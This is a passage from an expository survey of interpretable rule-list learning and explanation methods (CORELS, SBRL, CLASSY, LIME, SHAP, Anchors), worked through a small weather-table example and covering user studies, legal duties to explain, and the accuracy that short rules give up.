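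Vidal and Ferry note that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but not many features, because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features. They also describe methods that don't need a fixed set of candidates. In 2021, Yu and colleagues translated the problem into logical formulas for a general-purpose solver, which builds the rules during the search and minimises the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. Some methods for rule sets start with a few rules and repeatedly solve a smaller problem to find another rule worth adding. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to collect every list that scores almost as well as the best.

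### Lists that give probabilities

Benjamin Letham and colleagues introduced Bayesian rule lists in 2015 to predict strokes, and a faster version, scalable Bayesian rule lists (SBRL), followed in 2017. The user states how many rules to expect and how many conditions per rule. These numbers define a prior, the probability of each list before the program looks at the data. If the user expects five rules, a length of two is about half as probable under the prior as a length of five, and a length of ten is about a tenth as probable. SBRL multiplies a list's prior by the probability of the training classes given that list. It searches for a list with a high product by making random changes and tending to keep those that raise the product, so the list it finds isn't guaranteed to be the best.

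Each rule in the finished list gives a probability for each class. A common way to calculate these probabilities is to add one imaginary case of each class to the cases the rule covers, as JRip does when it scores a pruned rule. The probability of "no" is then 0.80 for the sunny-and-humid rule and 0.75 for the rainy-and-windy rule, while the default rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.91.

The prior can also reduce accuracy. In *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, Proença and van Leeuwen (2019) followed the recommended procedure for SBRL, using about 300 candidates and an expected list of five rules with one condition each. They then ran it again with the expected length set to the number of rules it had found. On a dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, SBRL classified 81% of cases correctly and JRip 98%. A player can win along any of eight lines of three squares,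 so the natural description has eight rules with three conditions each. Proença and van Leeuwen suspect that the prior penalises lists too heavily when their length is far from the expected length. SBRL is also limited to two classes.

### Description length as the only criterion

CLASSY, Proença and van Leeuwen's program, does not require the user to set an expected length and works with any number of classes. RIPPER grows and prunes each rule using other measures and applies description length only afterwards, while CLASSY also uses description length to choose the rules. In addition to the rules, CLASSY encodes the class of every training case, whereas RIPPER encodes only the misclassified cases.

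Each condition takes $\log_2 V$ bits, where $V$ is the number of possible conditions, and stating the number of conditions and rules takes a few more. The code for the classes starts with all classes equally likely and updates the probabilities after each case. For the three mornings covered by the sunny-and-humid rule, the first "no" takes 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the third 0.42, for a total of 2 bits.

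Under CLASSY's code, the two-rule weather list takes 20.8 bits for the rules and 6.9 for the classes, nearly 28 in total. With no rules, the classes take 14.9 bits, so by this measure the best list for the 14 rows is the default rule alone. In RIPPER's calculation, the two-rule list was better by 5 bits, largely because RIPPER uses 4.1 bits for each of these rules and CLASSY uses 9.2. If every row appeared three times, the two-rule list would also be better under CLASSY's code, with 31.8 bits against 41.9. Both programs follow the same principle, but on a sample this small the details of the code determine whether there is enough evidence for any rule.

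CLASSY's search is still greedy. It adds rules to the end of the list, each time taking the candidate that saves the most bits per case covered, and stops when no candidate saves any. This lets it choose from far more candidates than SBRL can. For one dataset of 351 cases, it had over 300,000. On a dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, it found four rules with one condition each and classified 87% of the test cases correctly. One of the four gives an animal that doesn't breathe a probability of 0.93 of being a fish and 0.07 of being a reptile.

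Across 17 datasets, CLASSY was about as accurate as most of the other tree and rule learners it was compared with. It tended to do better on test data when it had compressed the class labels in the training data more, with an absolute correlation of 0.92. Proença and van Leeuwen take this as independent support for their criterion, but we would expect a strong correlation anyway, because the labels in an easy dataset are easy both to compress and to predict.

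### Solving a sample exactly

Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, propose a way to use CORELS on datasets with millions of cases. Their program, SamRuLe, draws a random sample and runs CORELS or another exact method on it. The user chooses three numbers, $\varepsilon$, $\theta$ and $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the list $\tilde d$ found on the sample satisfies

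$$\ell(\tilde d) \le \ell(d^*) + \varepsilon \max\{\ell(d^*), \theta\},$$

where $\ell$ is the error plus a penalty per rule, measured on the full dataset, and $d^*$ is the best list for the full dataset. The guarantee is possible because a few short rules can classify the cases in only a limited number of ways, so a large enough sample gives a fair estimate of all their scores at once. The required sample size grows with the number of rules and conditions, and slowly with the number of features, but it does not depend on the size of the dataset.

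Pellegrina and Vandin compared SamRuLe with RIPPER and SBRL on eight datasets. RIPPER had the worst score on all six datasets where it finished, and they stopped it after 12 hours on the other two. SamRuLe always had the best score. SBRL matched or nearly matched it on four datasets and was up to 30% worse on the others. However, these scores were measured on the same data used to build the lists. SamRuLe is also designed to minimise this score, whereas RIPPER prunes rules that fit the training data. Pellegrina and Vandin also allowed only one condition per rule in this comparison, which would exclude both "no" rules of the weather list.

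The evidence on speed also needs caution, because Pellegrina and Vandin enlarged six datasets by copying each case 100 times. SamRuLe was far faster than CORELS on the enlarged data, but sampling would have saved almost nothing on the original "adult" dataset, which concerns people's incomes. That dataset has 32,561 cases, and with their settings, their formula requires a sample of about 32,500. For the mushroom dataset, which originally has 8,124 cases, the required sample is more than four times as large as the dataset.

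The guarantee is loose at these settings. The best possible score on the adult data is 0.176, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ SamRuLe could return a list that scores 0.264 and still meet the guarantee. SBRL's list, at 0.238, would also have met it. In practice, SamRuLe's lists scored between 0.176 and 0.178.

### A network that proposes rules

All these methods start from scratch on each new table. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) presents the Neural Rule Inducer (NRI), a neural network trained in advance to produce rules for new tables without retraining. It handles two classes and true-or-false features, and outputs a rule set in which every rule predicts the same class.

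NRI describes each possible condition by 18 statistics and ignores the names of the features. The statistics include how often the condition holds in each class and how often it occurs together with other conditions. When "no" is the class to predict, the description of "humidity is high" includes how often it holds on "no" mornings (80%) and on "yes" mornings (33%). A symptom in a medical table with the same statistics would get the same description. But two conditions can have identical statistics and cover different cases, so another part of the network compares each condition with the individual rows.

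The network then fills eight slots at the same time, each with one possible rule. For each slot, it estimates the probability that each condition belongs to the rule and the probability that the slot is in use. NRI keeps the slots whose probability of being in use is at least 0.5.

During training, the rules stay partly undecided so that the network can improve them by small steps. The degree to which a rule applies to a case is

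$$C = \prod_j \bigl(1 - z_j(1 - l_j)\bigr),$$

where $z_j$ is the probability that condition $j$ belongs to the rule and $l_j$ is 1 if the condition holds for the case and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rule includes "humidity is high" with probability 0.9, "outlook is sunny" with probability 0.8 and nothing else. It applies fully to a humid, sunny morning, but only to degree 0.2 to a humid, rainy one. Raising 0.8 slightly would lower that 0.2 slightly, so ordinary neural-network training can adjust the probabilities until the predictions improve.

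Phua trained NRI on about four million tables, all artificial. Each came from a random formula with up to six rules of up to four conditions, and had 6 to 12 features and 24 to 48 rows. Phua also added to each table three misleading features whose relation to the class was reversed in half of the rows. Training also penalises a rule that still applies after its selected conditions have been flipped. The weather table needs only eight true-or-false features, which is within the trained range, but it has fewer rows than any training table.

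NRI recovers simple rules much more often than complicated ones. When Phua tested it on new artificial tables with 12 features, it found a rule logically equivalent to the original in 99.5% of cases if the original had a single condition, 82% if it was one rule with three conditions, and 24% if it was four rules with three conditions each. Yet between 85% and 100% of predictions in these tests were correct, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that NRI has found the rule behind the data. If a table has more than 12 features, part of the network needs extra weights, which Phua sets at random and calls a pragmatic approximation. Most of the real datasets in the tests had more than 12 features, and on average NRI performed much worse than methods trained on each dataset separately.

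A person can read NRI's rules and check them against the table, but the network that proposes them is opaque. Nobody can follow why it chose one condition over another, whereas the gain RIPPER calculates for each condition explains its choices.

### Classification instructions from a language model

Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, replaces formal rules with instructions in ordinary English. In Narrative Learning, one language model, the "overseer", writes the instructions, and a cheaper one, the "underling", applies them to one case at a time. The first instruction is to choose randomly. After each round, the overseer receives the accuracy figures and a few training cases that the underling classified correctly and incorrectly, and writes new instructions. The process stops after three rounds without improvement on validation data, a part of the dataset reserved for such choices.

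Because a language model might write good rules for a famous dataset from memory, Baker disguised three public datasets by renaming the features and changing the numbers. Survival on the Titanic became the outcome of a medical treatment, with each passenger's age multiplied by three and relabelled as months of treatment. Breast tumours became exoplanets, and German loan applicants became coral reefs. Baker also created three artificial datasets, each with 200 cases and two features.

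The instructions vary widely in form. For the Titanic data, OpenAI's o1 wrote what is effectively a rule list with three rules and a default. Translated back, one of the rules predicts death for any male passenger who boarded at Southampton and was at least 3.33 years old. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a long scheme with percentage weights and an "adaptive sigmoid function" that it never specified. Nobody could apply that scheme by hand, so a rule written in plain English is not necessarily usable.

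Baker reports that Narrative Learning overtook seven baselines on five of the six datasets. The baselines include CORELS, Bayesian rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression, a statistical method that separates two classes with a straight boundary. But the published figures are inconsistent. Test accuracy on one artificial dataset is 100% in the text but 75% in the table of results. A baseline that always predicts the most common class should be right for about 62% of the Titanic passengers, but its accuracy in the table is 46%, and it is below 50% on five of the six datasets. Logistic regression scores 68% on an artificial dataset with a straight boundary and no noise, where it should be nearly perfect. Baker also doesn't state the sizes of the test sets. These figures can't establish whether Narrative Learning is more accurate than CORELS or any other baseline.

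The final classifier is also more complicated than a single set of instructions. Individual narratives varied widely in accuracy, so Baker combined them in groups of three that decide by majority vote, tried every possible trio and kept the one that did best on the validation data. Baker used 14 overseer models, and even one narrative from each allows 364 trios, so the best trio's validation score is probably partly due to luck. A person applying the classifier by hand would have to work through three narratives for every case and count the votes.

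## What a rule explains and what people take from it

When the first rule of the weather list applies, its two conditions are the entire reason for the answer. A later rule applies only if no earlier rule does, so the reason for its answer also includes the fact that the earlier rules' conditions were not met. The default line, "otherwise yes", has no conditions of its own and decides nine of the 14 rows. In full, it would read "if it is not both sunny and humid, and not both rainy and windy, then yes".

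That is more than anyone needs to know about a particular morning. Row 3 is overcast, and no overcast morning can satisfy either "no" rule, so the outlook alone settles the answer. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, make this idea precise. Write $\kappa(x)$ for the class that a model predicts for case $x$. A set of features $X$ is sufficient for the prediction $c$ on a case $v$ if

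$$\text{for every case } x:\quad (x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c.$$

The set is a minimal reason if leaving out any feature would break this guarantee. The default line covers four minimal reasons: the morning is overcast, it is sunny with normal humidity, it is rainy and calm, or it is calm with normal humidity. Some mornings have two of these reasons. Row 5, for example, is rainy and calm, and it is also calm with normal humidity.

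Quoting the rule that applied can therefore be misleading. In TechTarget's longer version of the list, the line that decides row 5 is "if humidity is normal, yes". But normal humidity doesn't guarantee a "yes", since row 6 also has normal humidity and is a "no". Row 5 would also get a "yes" without normal humidity, because the list gives "yes" for every rainy, calm morning.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a method that a person can follow by hand. The person starts with the conditions of the rule that applied and, for every earlier rule that predicts a different class, adds the first condition that the case fails. The result is always sufficient, but it may contain more than necessary. For example, row 13, which is overcast with normal humidity, fails the first "no" rule on humidity and the second on outlook, so the method returns both features, although outlook alone is sufficient.

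With two short rules, the excess is small and affects only rows 7 and 13. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev applied a similar procedure to lists that CN2 had learned from public datasets. On the worst datasets, about half the conditions in an average explanation were unnecessary. Decision trees were no better. In one published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, a path to a diagnosis has 19 tests, at least ten of which are unnecessary.

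### Why a minimal reason can be hard to find

To confirm that some features are sufficient, one has to check that no combination of values for the others changes the class. With true-or-false features, each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) proved that no method can find a minimal reason for every rule list in time that grows polynomially with the list's size, unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for a large family of problems most computer scientists believe to be hard. Fast methods do exist for decision trees, which is surprising given how similar trees and lists look.

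In practice the computation is quick. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used a logic solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, on 360 lists with between 6 and 2,055 rules. On a laptop, it found every minimal reason for every case within half an hour per list. They left out learners such as CORELS, partly because lists with only a couple of rules were of no interest for this test. A patient reader can work through a three-line list without a solver. The theorem matters most for lists with hundreds of rules, which few people would try to read.

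Working out what would change a prediction can also be harder than it looks. Row 14 is rainy, windy and humid. The prediction would change to "yes" if the wind dropped or the sky were overcast. If the sky were sunny, it would still be "no", because the first rule would apply instead of the second. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that for lists in general, even deciding whether any change to the features could alter the prediction belongs to the same family of hard problems.

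*Interpretable DNFs* (2025) sets a stricter standard: a model is interpretable only if every decision can be explained with a few features and reversed by changing a few. Among commonly used models, only shallow decision trees pass. Rule lists, random forests and neural networks all fail, because the number of features needed to explain a decision can grow in proportion to the total number of features. Since the standard is about the worst case, an individual rule list can still meet it, and the weather list does so easily.

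### Redundant conditions and overlapping rules

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) conclude in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that a person can read a minimal reason directly from a rule if rules for different classes never apply to the same case and no rule contains a redundant condition. They study rule sets and trees, and leave out lists because of the difficulties just described.

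A condition can be redundant because the rest of the rule already implies it. In one example, a rule requires a salary above zero and an age above 10, but everyone with a salary is at least 18. A condition can also be redundant because of other rules. Suppose a set contains "if outlook is overcast, yes" and "if humidity is normal, windy is false and outlook is not overcast, yes". Dropping "outlook is not overcast" would extend the second rule only to overcast cases, which the first rule already classifies as "yes".

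Siala and colleagues then tested the output of widely used programs. The rule sets from Orange, a free data-mining toolkit, had 175 rules on average, and about half of all pairs of rules for different classes overlapped. For Boomer, which adds up the votes of many rules and so relies on overlap, 99% of these pairs did. Two rules overlap if both could apply to some logically possible case, even if the data contain no such case. If we treat the longer weather list as a rule set, one of its four pairs of rules for different classes overlaps, because both rules apply to row 6.

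Decision trees have no overlapping paths, but many have redundant conditions. The analysis finished on 175 of 196 classification trees built with scikit-learn, a popular Python library. All 175 contained conditions that other paths made redundant, on average a third of their conditions. A program that searches for optimal trees produced less redundancy. Of its 177 trees, 135 had such conditions, which made up an average of 10% of the conditions in those trees. So even when a model is readable, the explanation a person reads from it may include unnecessary conditions or, if rules conflict, may not determine the answer.

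### Conditions and causes

A minimal reason still explains only the model's output, not the outcome in the world. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, use "cause" in this limited sense, for the effect of the inputs on the prediction. They also point out that a rule shows where a prediction holds but not where it stops holding. They score a rule by multiplying the share of covered cases that get the prediction by the share of uncovered cases that don't. The sunny-and-humid rule covers three rows, all "no", and nine of the other 11 rows get "yes", so its score is 1 × 9/11, or 0.82. It would be 1 if no row outside the rule got a "no".

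Even a score of 1 would not show that humidity keeps people indoors. The unnamed activity might need a companion who happens to be away on humid, sunny days. Lowering the humidity would then change the prediction without changing whether people do the activity.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

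A neural network was the most accurate model in that project, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. It had presumably learned the asthma pattern from the same data, and it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable additive model to data on about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and for those with a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason.

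The rule exposed the problem only because doctors knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Checking the rule against test data would not have caught it, because the test patients had received the same care. A misleading rule about a feature that nobody has expectations about, such as band 12 of a sonar echo, could go unnoticed in a readable list for years.

### LIME, SHAP and Anchors

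We can use the weather list to show how the three best-known methods of post-hoc explanation work if we pretend that we can get predictions from it but can't read it. We use row 8, a sunny, mild, humid and calm morning, and count "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It creates many variations of the case, has the model classify them, and gives more importance to those closest to the original. Then it fits a simple model to these classifications, usually a weighted sum of the features, whose weights are the explanation. The user chooses how quickly a variation's importance falls with distance, and this choice can change the explanation. If all 36 possible mornings count equally, the calm wind gets as large a weight as the high humidity, in the opposite direction. If a morning's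 importance halves with every feature that differs from row 8, the wind's weight is half as large as the humidity's. LIME normally draws its variations at random, so small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same case, as Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen note in *NeuroRule* (2026).

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. It starts from the average prediction and reveals the features of the case one at a time. Each feature's score is the average change it produces in the expected prediction over all possible orders. The average prediction over the 36 mornings is 1/3. Learning first that row 8 is sunny raises the expected prediction to 1/2, a gain of 1/6. If we already know that the morning is humid, learning that it is sunny raises the expected prediction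 from 1/2 to 1. Averaged over all the orders, the outlook's score is 0.42. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, here 2/3.

| Method, applied to row 8 | Sunny | Mild | High humidity | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all mornings equal | +0.25 | 0 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| LIME, nearby mornings favoured | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| SHAP | +0.42 | 0 | +0.33 | −0.08 |

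All three rows of the table give the wind a negative score because calm weather makes "no" less likely on average, since wind matters on rainy mornings. But on a sunny, humid morning the list predicts "no" whatever the wind does, and a reader of the rule would see that immediately. The scores also don't show that sun and humidity produce a "no" only in combination.

Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, produces a rule instead of scores. It looks for a few conditions of the case that keep the prediction the same at least, say, 95% of the time when the other features vary at random. Among rules that meet this target, it prefers one that covers more cases. For row 8 it would ideally find "sunny and humid", the list's own rule. For row 5, "calm" is not enough because the list predicts "yes" for only 83% of calm mornings. Anchors would have to add either "rainy" or "normal humidity".

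Each of these rules describes how a model treats cases similar to one example, and two rules can contradict each other elsewhere. Siala and colleagues repeated the original Anchors experiments on three datasets, covering income, re-arrest and loans, with four kinds of model on each. They found conflicting rules in all 12 combinations, with conflicts in 0.25% to over 9% of pairs. For a neural network that predicts income, 597 Anchors rules included 3,212 pairs that could give opposite predictions for the same person.

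### Checking an explanation against its model

The usual measure of a post-hoc explanation is fidelity, which for a classifier is the share of cases where a prediction based on the explanation matches the model's. If we use the second LIME explanation to predict "no" whenever its weighted sum is above one half, it agrees with the weather list on 30 of the 36 mornings, a fidelity of 83%. The six mornings it gets wrong are all the rainy and windy ones. LIME is designed to describe the model only near row 8, and if nearby mornings count for more, as they did in the fitting, fidelity rises to 92%. The explanation still leaves out the entire second rule, and a reader couldn't tell that from either score.

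Fidelity to a yes-or-no answer also depends on where the model's owner sets the threshold. Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, observe that moving the threshold can change an explanation even when the model doesn't change. They rank all cases by the model's predicted probability and look for short lists of rules that cover the highest-ranked cases. On six real datasets, lists of at most five rules came within 7.4% of the best average rank that any explanation could reach. These lists describe which cases the model is most confident about but don't explain the rest of its behaviour.

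Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compare explanation methods by how well a model's predictions can be rebuilt from the explanations alone. They average the scores that SHAP or LIME gives to each value of a feature, add up these averages for a new case, and measure how closely the sum follows the model's output. In experiments on 13 real and 9 artificial datasets, the ranking depended on whether the features were related. Partial dependence plots, an older method that draws one curve per feature, did slightly better than SHAP when the features were unrelated, but SHAP did best on real data with related features.

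They also tested the measures used to grade explanations, by deliberately damaging an explanation and checking whether its grade fell. Some widely used measures gave the damaged version a higher grade, so when two methods disagree about a case, a user can't rely on a quality score alone to choose between them. The rebuilding test is also limited because it adds up one effect per feature, so a method scores no higher for revealing an interaction such as "sunny and humid".

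### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that for decisions about bail, parole, credit or treatment, people should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. Even when its predictions match, it may rely on different variables from the model. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest, with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself. An explanation such as "high risk because the defendant is black" could then predict the tool's output well but be wrong about how the tool calculated it.

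Some correct explanations contain too little information to be useful. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. The maps show which parts of the image mattered but not how the classifier used them.

Rudin's other objections concern everyday use. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to factor that in, which is hard without knowing what the score already includes. The tool also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a rule that needs three facts. And when a second model is used to explain an opaque one, there are two models to repair if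 something goes wrong.

All of this assumes that a readable model of similar accuracy is available, as Rudin believes it usually is for data in tables. In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin accepts opaque models where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can check the output, as when software outlines organs in a scan. Rudin adds that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for a large language model.

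### Replies to Rudin

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations only approximate the model but argue that they can still help. Human experts often can't say how they really reached a judgment, and we rely on them anyway. Scientific models leave out or distort a great deal and still help people understand. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with an AI system's help. When the system also highlighted the regions that had influenced it, the radiologists' accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher than with its predictions alone, because they were better at recognising when to overrule it.

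Other studies give reasons to doubt post-hoc explanations. In one, explanations that contained no information led people to report about as much trust as real ones did. In another, explanation methods produced reassuring pictures for untrained neural networks. Some experiments found that explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's errors. The safest conclusion is that post-hoc explanations help with some tasks and some users, and that a hospital would have to test them on its own tasks and users.

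*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adds that some systems are already in place, or work with images and sound, and can only be explained afterwards. It also cites user studies in which people considered a neural network with SHAP scores explainable. But people's sense that they understand a model is weak evidence that they do. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) treats the contrast between people's self-reports and their behaviour when tested as key to understanding the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations.

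Rudin's argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would have to equal the model holds for an explanation of the whole model, but not for an explanation of one prediction. "The morning is overcast" is a perfectly faithful reason for the "yes" on row 3, and it is much shorter than the list. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva mention earlier work that computed such exact reasons for boosted trees, a kind of opaque ensemble. But an exact reason can still be long, and it does not explain the rest of the model.

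Kodavanti and colleagues instead learn from the opaque model and then replace it. Their program, NeuroRule, evolves a set of rules by repeatedly recombining and altering candidates and keeping those that best match a neural network's predictions. On three medical datasets, the rules sometimes predicted better than the network, particularly for unusual patients. In such cases the rules could replace the network, which is close to what Rudin recommends.

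### Experiments with readers

The discussion so far has assumed an ideal reader. In experiments, how well real people understand a model depends partly on its format. Huysmans and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility...* (2011), gave 51 business students credit-decision models in several formats and asked questions such as how a model would classify a given applicant. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid so that each applicant matches exactly one column. They did less well with decision trees and if-then rules. As the models grew, answers became slower and less accurate in every format.

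Putting rules in order also seems to make them harder to understand. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, asked students to answer questions about a model and to describe in writing which cases belonged to a class. The students were faster and more accurate with an unordered rule set than with a rule list. This may be because students using the list had to work out which earlier rules had failed. However, the method for learning these sets limits conflicts between rules only on the cases in the training data, so a new case can still receive two answers.

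Lage and colleagues studied what makes a rule set hard to use in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). In six online experiments with 150 people each, participants used rules to recommend meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, whose tastes and illnesses nobody could know in advance. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether it would change if one input changed. Longer rule sets slowed them down, and newly defined terms that stood for a combination of conditions slowed them down most. Accuracy fell much less than speed, so people could mostly follow complicated rules if they took the time.

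People who can follow a model don't necessarily notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see how it calculated its estimate. These models were weighted sums, not rules, but the result is relevant to any readable model. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's estimates but no better at deciding when to follow them. For apartments with unusual features, where the model made large errors, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting those errors than people who couldn't, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The doctors in the pneumonia project were specialists who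 examined a model before anyone used it, which may explain why reading the model helped them and not the people pricing apartments.

Rules can also help people predict what an opaque model will do. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin gave 26 students explanations of a few predictions and asked what the model would do with new cases. When the students chose to make a prediction, they were right more often with Anchors rules than with LIME scores, and they needed less time. A rule makes clear which new cases it applies to, while readers have to guess this from a list of scores.

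Selbæk and Hammer present their rebuilding test as an automatic substitute for experiments of this kind that saves the cost of recruiting people. They grant that the test is narrower, because it measures what a formula can extract from an explanation rather than what a person can understand.

### Which rules people believe

Rule learning algorithms are designed to favor short rules, and their designers have often assumed that readers prefer them too. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) tested this assumption in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*. They showed people recruited online pairs of rules about subjects such as the quality of life in cities, traffic accidents, films and poisonous mushrooms, and collected about 3,000 judgments on which rule was more plausible. People showed no strong preference for short rules, and in some subjects they slightly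 preferred longer ones. An extra condition can make a rule sound better informed, even though it usually means that the rule is based on fewer cases. Plausibility is also different from understanding, since people can easily follow a rule that they find hard to believe.

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, discuss how 20 known errors of human judgment may affect the way people read rules. One is insensitivity to sample size, the tendency to give too much weight to how strong the evidence looks and too little to how much of it there is. Psychologists have found it even among colleagues trained in statistics. A rule's precision corresponds to the strength of the evidence. Its support, the number or share of cases that it covers and predicts correctly, corresponds to the amount. In their example, one rule about films has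 a precision of 90% and a support of 1%, and another has a precision of 80% and a support of 10%. The first looks better, but the second has ten times as much support.

Their paper is a review with no experiment on rules, but the 2020 study by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim supports the prediction. When people saw each rule's precision and support, their judgments followed precision and hardly responded to support. Such readers would fully trust the rainy-and-windy rule, which has 100% precision but is based on two mornings.

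Kliegr and colleagues suggest replacing percentages with counts, since psychologists have found that people make fewer errors of judgment when they see frequencies. Readers of the film rule would then see that 100 films match its conditions and 80 of them have a good rating. For the weather list, the program could print "no, on 2 of 2 mornings" after the second rule. This change is easy to make and shows readers how few mornings the rule is based on, but someone would have to test, on rules specifically, whether readers then discount the rule by the right amount.

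### Legal duties to explain

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that European data-protection law contains a right to an explanation, which older legal scholarship had denied, as Rudin and colleagues noted in 2021. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the score. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be. If the company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's. The judgment does not require a readable model.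 The explanation it requires is closer to an answer to the row 14 question, what would have changed the result, which a company can work out for an opaque model by trying variations.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to people significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This does not require a readable model either. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main obligations for these systems until as late as December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter that would be delayed, but it refers to the same systems, so its practical starting date is less clear than the timetable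 suggests.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle people who are refused credit to know the specific principal reasons. "Your score was too low" does not count as a reason, and the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that these requirements also apply when lenders use complicated algorithms. A lender may use an opaque model but must be able to extract accurate reasons from it. The SHAP score for wind on row 8 shows how an explanation can include a factor that made no difference to the case. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports that financial companies already use both readable models and summaries of opaque ones.

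Laws of this kind let the party with an interest in the result choose the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company can pick the one that suits it from many defensible explanations of the same decision, and that no one can detect this. It concludes that lawmakers who want to allow no such discretion have to forbid opaque models. Rudin has proposed a rule that is close to a ban. For decisions that deeply affect people's lives, a company could use an opaque model only after proving that no readable model is about as accurate.

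## How much accuracy short rules give up

The effect of Rudin's proposal depends largely on how much accuracy readable models usually give up. A rule list divides all possible cases into a few blocks, one for each rule and one for the default, and gives every case in a block the same answer. It loses little accuracy when the classes fall into a few such blocks, as in the weather table. It loses more when many features each shift the answer slightly, or when the chance of a "yes" changes gradually.

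### Many weak reasons

Suppose a tennis player plays when at least three of five conditions are favourable: the ground is dry, the air is mild, the wind is calm, a court is free and a partner has time. Each is favourable on half of all mornings, independently of the others. That makes 32 equally common kinds of morning, and the player plays on 16 of them. A scoring system can state this pattern exactly by giving one point for each favourable condition and predicting play at three or more points.

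No single feature is very informative. The rule "if a partner has time, yes, otherwise no" is right on 22 of the 32 kinds of morning, or 69%. No classifier that uses only three of the five features can get more than 26 right (81%). A list that uses all five can do better:

1. If the ground is dry and the air is mild, then yes.
2. If the ground is wet and the air is not mild, then no.
3. If the wind is calm and a court is free, then yes.
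4. If it is windy and no court is free, then no.
5. If a partner has time, then yes.
6. Otherwise no.

This list gets 30 of the 32 mornings right (94%). It fails when the ground and the air are both favourable and nothing else is, and when they are both unfavourable and everything else is favourable. RIPPER can't produce this list, because with two classes all its rules predict the same class. RIPPER would need ten rules with three conditions each to get every morning right, one for each way of choosing three favourable things out of five.

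Short rules lose more accuracy as the number of weak features grows. If the player needs five of nine features to be favourable, a rule with one condition is right 64% of the time, and a rule using three features is right at most 71% of the time. A list of nine rules built from pairs, like the one above, reaches 82%. RIPPER would need 126 rules with five conditions each to make no mistakes, while the scoring system still fits on one line.

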